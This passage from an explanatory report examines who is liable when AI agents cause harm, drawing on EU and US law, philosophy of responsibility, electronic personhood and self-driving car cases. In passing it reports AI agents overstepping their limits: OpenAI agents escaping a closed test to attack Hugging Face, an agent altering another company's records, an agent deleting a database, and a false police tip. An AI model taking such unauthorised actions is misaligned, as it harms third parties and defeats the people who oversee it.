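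Lawsuits also work poorly for small harms spread over many people. If an AI agent overcharges a million customers by 5 euros each, they lose 5 million euros in total, but hardly anyone will sue over 5 euros. Class actions can help, as they did with Robodebt, but only if a lawyer learns of the harm and thinks the case is worth bringing.

Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and it costs little to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that a combination is often best. A combination seems to suit AI, because laboratories know far more about their models than any regulator does, but many victims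 never learn that software made the decision and so don't know they could sue.

### Duties before any harm

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit, pricing health insurance or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices.

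The provider, which would be the software firm in the pharmacy case, must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. It must design the system so that events are logged automatically and people can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The rules on human oversight refer explicitly to automation bias. The deployer must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the logs for at least six months.

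For most systems, none of this requires a person to approve each decision. A benefits office could let software refuse claims on its own, as long as someone competent monitored it and could step in. That may be sensible, given how badly reviewers did in the experiments described earlier, but a supervisor overseeing 10,000 refusals a day will still miss individual mistakes.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Earlier that year, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Systems already in use will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A scheme like Robodebt probably wouldn't count as AI, because it only applied a rule that people had written.

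Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and can sign a voluntary code that sets out how. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who in the company oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Assigning these roles addresses a real problem. One OpenAI team noticed agents getting online weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but managers didn't act in time.

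### Rights when a machine decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

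In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender turned down a loan applicant. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that it only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and that the bank decided whether to lend. If the score didn't count as a decision, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

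The ruling can apply to the company that supplied the score, even when a human signs the decision. If European law had applied to nH Predict, the tool's estimate could well have counted as the decision, since staff seem to have had little freedom to depart from it. The outcome would be less clear if staff followed a score 60% of the time, and a court would need to know what else they considered.

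The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the credit agency had used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. Hardly anyone would sue for damages over such a small contract, but an explanation lets a customer find and correct a mistake that might later lead a bank to refuse them a mortgage.

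These rights may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract even when a person could have made them. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser rule that generally lets companies automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

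### Powers after the harm

A company that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems is normally 15 million euros or 3%. A regulator could therefore take back all the money from the 5-euro overcharges in a single case, though the customers wouldn't automatically get any of it.

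The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and within 10 if someone has died. By comparison, the Philadelphia police didn't hear about Claude's false tip for almost twelve weeks. Because the deadline starts when the provider learns of the incident, the duty works only if providers also monitor their systems. It wouldn't have shortened most of the delay in Philadelphia if nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip.

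The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so its regulators rely on older powers. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a new investigation covering Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies over possible violations. Axios later reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

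The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, and it can count a small harm to many people as substantial. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that this power could help hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order, so the first victims may see little direct benefit.

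On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told the companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that it would not tolerate late notice or "a failure to take responsibility". But the White House can't create new fines or crimes without Congress, so enforcement depends on what existing law allows other agencies to do.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government pause or shut down dangerous systems. Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill targets companies with $500 million in revenue or models that used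 $100 million of computing power, with fines of up to $20 million a day. According to Lieu's office, companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and other records for investigators.

### The intent gap in criminal law

Prosecutors have charged nobody over the Hugging Face attack, but Ohm said at the Senate hearing that the published reports on it would read like an indictment with the defendant's own confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

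The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person they can charge, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider charges under the current law.

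A recent civil case supports the same conclusion. In August, an appeals court rejected the order that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the court treated a person, not the agent, as the one accessing the site under the hacking law. With a shopping agent, that person could be the customer who asked it to buy something. In the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to identify anyone who chose to access the company's systems.

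People who favour prosecution sometimes cite the case of Robert Morris, a student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet. Morris hadn't meant to cause that damage, but the courts upheld his conviction because he had deliberately written the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, wanted their agents to attack only targets inside a closed test, and had tried, inadequately, to keep them there.

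Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. This is a good argument for calling later incidents reckless, but a weaker one for calling them intentional, because a company can know that its product will cause harm without intending it, as car makers know that some of their cars will kill people.

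The gap could widen if agents hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that is given a lawful goal and commits a crime to achieve it, using a human worker it found on a gig platform. Suppose the pharmacy's agent paid a courier to collect boxes that belonged to someone else. The courier thinks the job is honest, the manager only asked for more stock, and the software can't have a guilty mind, so nobody has the intent for theft even though all its physical elements are present.

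### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would add "AI agent operators" and "AI agent developers" to the hacking law. Operators and developers could then face criminal and civil liability.

According to Mills, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a stricter condition, that the operator must know the agent will recklessly cause such harm. The difference matters for the pharmacy chain, which certainly knew that it was running an agent but almost certainly didn't know that the agent would alter a wholesaler's records.

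It is also unclear how software could be reckless, since recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. Courts might ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been reckless, or look at the operator's own conduct. Hawley's announcement of the bill fits the second approach better, since the bill would, according to Roll Call, make users liable for reckless deployment.

A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. This standard is easier to apply because a court can examine the safeguards without deciding what the agent "meant". After the incidents of 2026, no leading laboratory could credibly claim not to know what its agents can do, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

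葉 reports that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could both prosecute. The bill's supporters want individuals to be at risk of punishment too, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The existing hacking law lets many victims with losses of at least $5,000 sue, and the new civil liability would presumably work similarly. Ohm wants Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested giving consumers an explicit right to sue developers and deployers after an agent's attack, with strict liability for deaths and serious injuries.

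The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it, while LaCasse described only plans to do so. The bill isn't law, and like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Cost, delay and punishment without intent

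Safety rules cost money even when nothing would have gone wrong without them. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's technical requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. These costs burden a small software firm more than a laboratory. Several Republicans at the Senate hearing worried that regulation would help China catch up. But rules can also save money by giving a task to the right party, for example by making the software firm test its agent once so that every pharmacy doesn't have to.

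New rules also take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before anyone sold agents like the pharmacy's, and its main duties will take effect more than six and a half years after that. In the United States, the plaintiffs' lawyer Ryan Clarkson told Axios that there is "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that firms like his can act almost as private attorneys general. Lawsuits aren't quick either, since the cases against Workday and UnitedHealth both began in 2023. Using broad existing powers, as the FTC is doing, is a better answer to delay, but companies then have to guess what the regulator will consider unfair.

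The most serious objection is to punishing people for harm they didn't intend. Prison and a criminal record carry blame in a way that damages don't. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress that investigators should focus on people who build models to commit crimes, and shouldn't punish someone who made a lawful product that a criminal then changed. That is an easier case than the Hugging Face attack, in which no criminal interfered. In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered the closer comparison of a tiger's owner who leaves its cage unlocked. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but is still responsible for not locking the cage.

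Criminal law already punishes some people who did nothing wrong on purpose. In *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), the House of Lords upheld a British pharmacy's conviction for supplying medicines on forged prescriptions, even though the pharmacy hadn't known they were forged. Krook wants similar strict liability offences for AI users who take commonly known risks and for AI developers who cause public harm.

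The threat of prosecution may also discourage AI companies from disclosing mistakes. In Britain, pharmacists feared prosecution for honest dispensing errors, and the government worried that they were hiding mistakes from which others could learn. In 2018 it introduced a defence for inadvertent errors, with conditions that include promptly telling the patient. If OpenAI's report does read like a confession, lawyers may advise other companies not to write such reports. A sensible criminal law would therefore be more lenient towards companies that look for incidents and disclose them, and would punish concealment harshly. The Hawley-Murphy bill's test for developers partly meets this objection because it requires unreasonable conduct, not just a bad result.

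### The pharmacy case

The AI Act might not help the patient, because dispensing medicines isn't on its list of high-risk uses and an agent that only repeats a doctor's prescription may not count as a medical device. If the agent did count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the software firm would have to look for dose errors in advance and would probably install a dose limit as a result. That duty would only begin in August 2028.

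An older rule could help more. In Britain, a pharmacist must supervise the supply of prescription medicines, so a chain that left the whole job to an agent would probably be breaking the law as soon as it sent the first parcel. An inspector could stop it before anyone was hurt, and the chain might worry more about losing its registration than about a claim for 80,000 euros.

The patient might also recover the 80,000 euros under the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for harm from a breach of its rules. An automated decision based on health data normally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it. If the chain had neither, the patient could argue that choosing the strength was an unlawful automated decision and that a human check would have prevented the overdose. The chain would reply that the agent made a clerical error and didn't decide anything about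 the patient. *SCHUFA* suggests that European courts read "decision" broadly, but they haven't settled a case like this one.

The GDPR doesn't help the wholesaler, because it protects people and not companies. The Hawley-Murphy bill would help it more, if American law applied. Altering another company's records is the kind of damage the hacking law covers, so the wholesaler could try to recover its 50,000 euros without showing that the chain owed it a duty of care. It could sue the laboratory for lacking reasonable safeguards, and perhaps the chain, depending on what an operator has to know. The bill wouldn't help the patient, because the hacking law doesn't cover an overdose.

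A fine wouldn't directly compensate either victim. If a regulator fined the chain 100,000 euros, the money would normally go to the state. A small pharmacy that was fined might have less left to compensate the patient. The regulator could reduce the fine for a chain that had already paid its victims, which would give the chain a reason to settle early.

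## Whether anyone is to blame, and whether the AI itself could be liable

When an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, prosecutors may find nobody with a guilty mind. Some philosophers think there may also be nobody who deserves moral blame for what the machine does, a problem they call a responsibility gap. If they are right, it can seem unfair to make anybody pay for the harm, unless the AI system itself could pay.

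### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer knows how the machine should behave, and the operator learns this from the manual. A person who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

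A machine that learns on the job upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on experiences that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Such a lift learns partly by making errors, so they aren't a sign of bad programming. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for the wait. Society could avoid this gap in responsibility by giving up such machines, but he doesn't think that is realistic.

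Most language models stop learning after training, so the pharmacy's agent probably wouldn't keep learning in use as the lift does. The laboratory therefore has more control than Matthias's manufacturer, but it may not have more knowledge, since it can't predict what the model will do with a manager's vague message.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an aircraft with no pilot deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the aircraft has learned from experience since then. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery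 shells that may miss, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chose its own target. The aircraft can't take the blame either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because armies owe it even to their enemies that someone can answer for each killing. But the argument depends on the machine having something like its own beliefs and values. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be enough like artillery for the officer to be held responsible. An AI agent that misreads a dose is much more like a stray shell than like an aircraft that decides to kill prisoners.

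### Blame for taking the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that people can be to blame for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and badly injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car, but is responsible because they knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. Lauwaert and Oimann apply the same reasoning to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. It is enough that the driver or commander knew, or should have known, that accidents of that kind can happen, even if they didn't foresee the particular one.

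Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control but who are too young to be blamed. Lauwaert and Oimann use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, because most people would blame the officer who gave a child soldier the gun if the child killed civilians.

This reply works best when the risk was unreasonable. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist, but people don't normally blame a careful driver who does. A hospital that switches to a more accurate diagnostic machine also knows the machine will harm some patients, but it would be odd to blame the hospital for choosing the smaller risk. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

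The pharmacy chain's managers knew that software makes mistakes but let it dispense medicines without a check or a dose limit. They deserve some blame for the overdose, even though they couldn't have predicted which patient would suffer it. Blame is harder to assign for the wholesaler's altered records, because a manager who had never heard of an agent breaking into another company's systems might honestly and reasonably not have thought of it. That excuse is much weaker after the incidents of 2026.

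In many accidents, several people are to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers hadn't given the captain a warning light. It is hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but that doesn't mean nobody deserves any. Similarly, at least four companies could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database.

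### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with them. The parents can demand an explanation. In Kiener's view, people who cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did everything right.

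Often several people must answer for the same accident. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

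But explaining a harm doesn't mean accepting blame or paying for it. Kiener distinguishes this duty from strict liability and thinks a blameless driver can satisfy it with a short answer, such as "I did my best, but I failed". The pharmacy patient could therefore demand an account from the chain, the software firm and the laboratory, and still bear the 80,000-euro loss. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral and public accountability, and people's active duty to prevent harm. Kiener's proposal helps with the accountability gaps but doesn't settle who is culpable.

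In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This answers Sparrow's worry that punishing an officer would be unfair, since the officer has agreed to it. But signing doesn't give a general knowledge of what the robot will do or control over it, so the general may accept the punishment without deserving the blame. It is easier to accept a financial loss in advance, as companies do whenever they give a warranty.

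### Paying without being to blame

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but courts often separate them. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. England's Court of Appeal judged her by the standard of an experienced driver and held her liable, although Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that she wasn't morally at fault. Under strict liability, a court can order a defendant to pay without finding any fault at all.

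Victims can therefore be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Matthias mentions in a footnote that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The gap in blame still matters in negligence law, but that is a reason to compensate the patient under a different rule. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, reach this conclusion from a related problem. They argue that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate, and that courts should then stop trying to trace the cause. They propose strict liability or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or particular sectors.

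Matthias's concern about injustice still has some force when an individual has to pay. A company can include the expected cost of accidents in its prices, but if someone's personal agent unexpectedly causes 80,000 euros of damage, paying for it without insurance could feel much like a punishment.

Lauwaert and Oimann think a gap in blame might not matter much even morally. Society blames people partly to prevent further harm, but a programmer may be able to prevent it by repairing the system. Blame also affirms that the victim mattered, but a funeral can do that too. Their argument is only partly convincing, because someone needs a reason to make the repair, and families often want to know who made the decisions that led to a death. The Robodebt refunds, for example, didn't reveal which officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

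### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, and the operator suffers for it.

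One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it by the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but someone else had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had skimped on testing valves.

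Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made the basic mistake of raising the nose when they should have lowered it. But years of automated flying had given the two junior pilots little practice at flying by hand. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and the warning started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

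Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had spent months tracing the cause to the software by the time the accidents became widely known, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, as in 2018, when coverage of a fatal Uber crash soon focused on the test car's safety driver.

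Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, but blame can affect liability. People who think an accident was their own fault may never claim the compensation the law would give them. A rule that protects a developer whenever a human approves the output also gives companies a reason to add an approver, whether or not that person can check the output properly. Suppose the pharmacy chain had asked one pharmacist to approve 1,000 prescriptions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The log would record that a pharmacist had approved the double dose. The chain would probably still have to compensate the patient, but the pharmacist could face disciplinary proceedings for missing an error that hardly anyone could have caught.

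### Making the AI system a legal person

Another proposal is to make the AI system itself liable. It can't currently owe duties in English law, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI is legally an object, not a person, wherever the law has settled the matter. But legislatures can create new legal persons, as they did with companies.

In February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It said that for the time being a human had to be responsible.

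The resolution's other suggestions indicate how a scheme might work, though it didn't set out a full one. Each robot would have a number in a European register and a link to a compensation fund. The people who made, owned or used the robot would pay into the fund, either once or throughout the robot's life, and the law might also require them to insure it. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damage to property. This would help the pharmacy patient, who could claim from one fund without finding out which of three companies had made the mistake.

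Companies are the obvious comparison for an AI with legal personality. A company can own property, make contracts and be sued, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against electronic personality for robots in March 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts signed it, and Euronews (2018) quotes them calling the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". UP' Magazine, which counted 220 signatories, reports their argument that a company has people to represent and direct it, while a robot would not.

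A legislature could solve that problem by appointing someone to act for the AI. New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, and two people act on its behalf. Alexander and colleagues explain that in such cases the legal person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. An electronic person could similarly be a fund with human managers, but then it would do little that an ordinary company can't. The pharmacy chain could already set up a subsidiary to own and run the agent.

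That possibility also illustrates the chief objection, reported by Gizmodo, that the law would let manufacturers "off the liability hook". In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner had allegedly divided the business into ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. New York's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable. A laboratory or software firm could do the same with thousands of agents, each a separate legal person with a small fund.

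The European Parliament's resolution was inconsistent on this point. It suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and users who contributed to a fund, but also said that victims shouldn't receive less compensation just because a machine had harmed them, except in cases of property damage.

By October 2020, the European Parliament had changed its approach. It voted 626 to 25 for *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which asked for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. CDSL's post *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* quotes the Parliament's statement that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience", but argues that the Parliament was wrong.

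The idea of granting AI systems legal personhood has returned as AI agents have become more capable. Alexander and colleagues think treating every future system as an object could make the law incoherent, for instance if people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. They would consider personhood only for sufficiently advanced systems, and accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases without it. In 2025, Ohio legislators proposed a bill to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from becoming legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang's 2026 proposal avoids the dispute, because an enterprise can pay for an agent's mistakes without anyone treating the agent as a person.

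In the pharmacy case, the result would depend on how much money was available to pay claims against the agent. Suppose its fund held 50,000 euros and the law recognised both the patient's claim for 80,000 and the wholesaler's for 50,000. If they shared the fund in proportion to their losses, the patient would receive about 30,800 euros and the wholesaler about 19,200. If they couldn't sue anyone else, they would bear the remaining 80,000 euros themselves. An insurance policy for 500,000 euros would cover both claims, whether it was in the agent's name or the chain's.

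Legal personality could also make the chain pay more, because the agent could then commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. If courts treated the agent as the chain's employee, the chain would owe the patient the full 80,000 euros. But a legislature could achieve the same result without legal personality by making deployers liable for their agents' mistakes.

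## What self-driving cars show

Courts and legislatures have already decided who pays for some crashes involving self-driving cars, without making any car a legal person. Who pays depends largely on how closely a human had to supervise the car. SAE International, an engineering association, grades automation by how much supervision it needs. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, explains the scale. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within set limits, such as a particular city. Level 5 cars, which could drive in all conditions, don't exist yet.

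### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat as a backup. Federal investigators at the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

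| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
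| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control of the car to Vasquez | Turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. It therefore kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object, standing still or moving along the next lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe.

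The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

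Uber relied on Vasquez to catch what the software missed. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, while her phone streamed a television show. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test on the same road, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance the Uber would have covered in about ten seconds. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

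Uber had made inattention more likely. The previous autumn it had cut each car's crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's choice of where to cross as contributing factors.

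Only Vasquez faced charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber and passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case then returned to the first office. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, reports that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

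The journal article raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to react instantly. Nobody could have done much with an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she could have prevented the death. Uber could also have prevented it by keeping a second person in the car or replacing the braking system it had switched off. Prosecutors who look for the last person able to stop an accident will nearly always identify the person supervising the system.

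### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil court can divide responsibility more finely. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

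Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had his foot on the accelerator and wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

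The two compensation figures are Tesla's one-third share of losses that the jury valued at about $129 million. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own share. McGee had settled with the victims separately, but few drivers could pay anything close to the remaining $86 million. Under the European directive on defective products, by contrast, a manufacturer can't reduce the victim's award because someone else was also careless. A percentage split may leave most of the loss with the victim when one of the two parties is an ordinary driver, though it looks fair between two companies that can both pay.

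The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Several groups filed briefs supporting the appeal in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, says the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. That isn't a strong objection on its own, because courts have long been willing to find a whole industry's precautions inadequate, as they did with the tugs that had no radios.

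The dispute over punitive damages is closer. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave recklessly even if it is only a third responsible for an accident. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending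 in August.

### Cars that nobody has to watch

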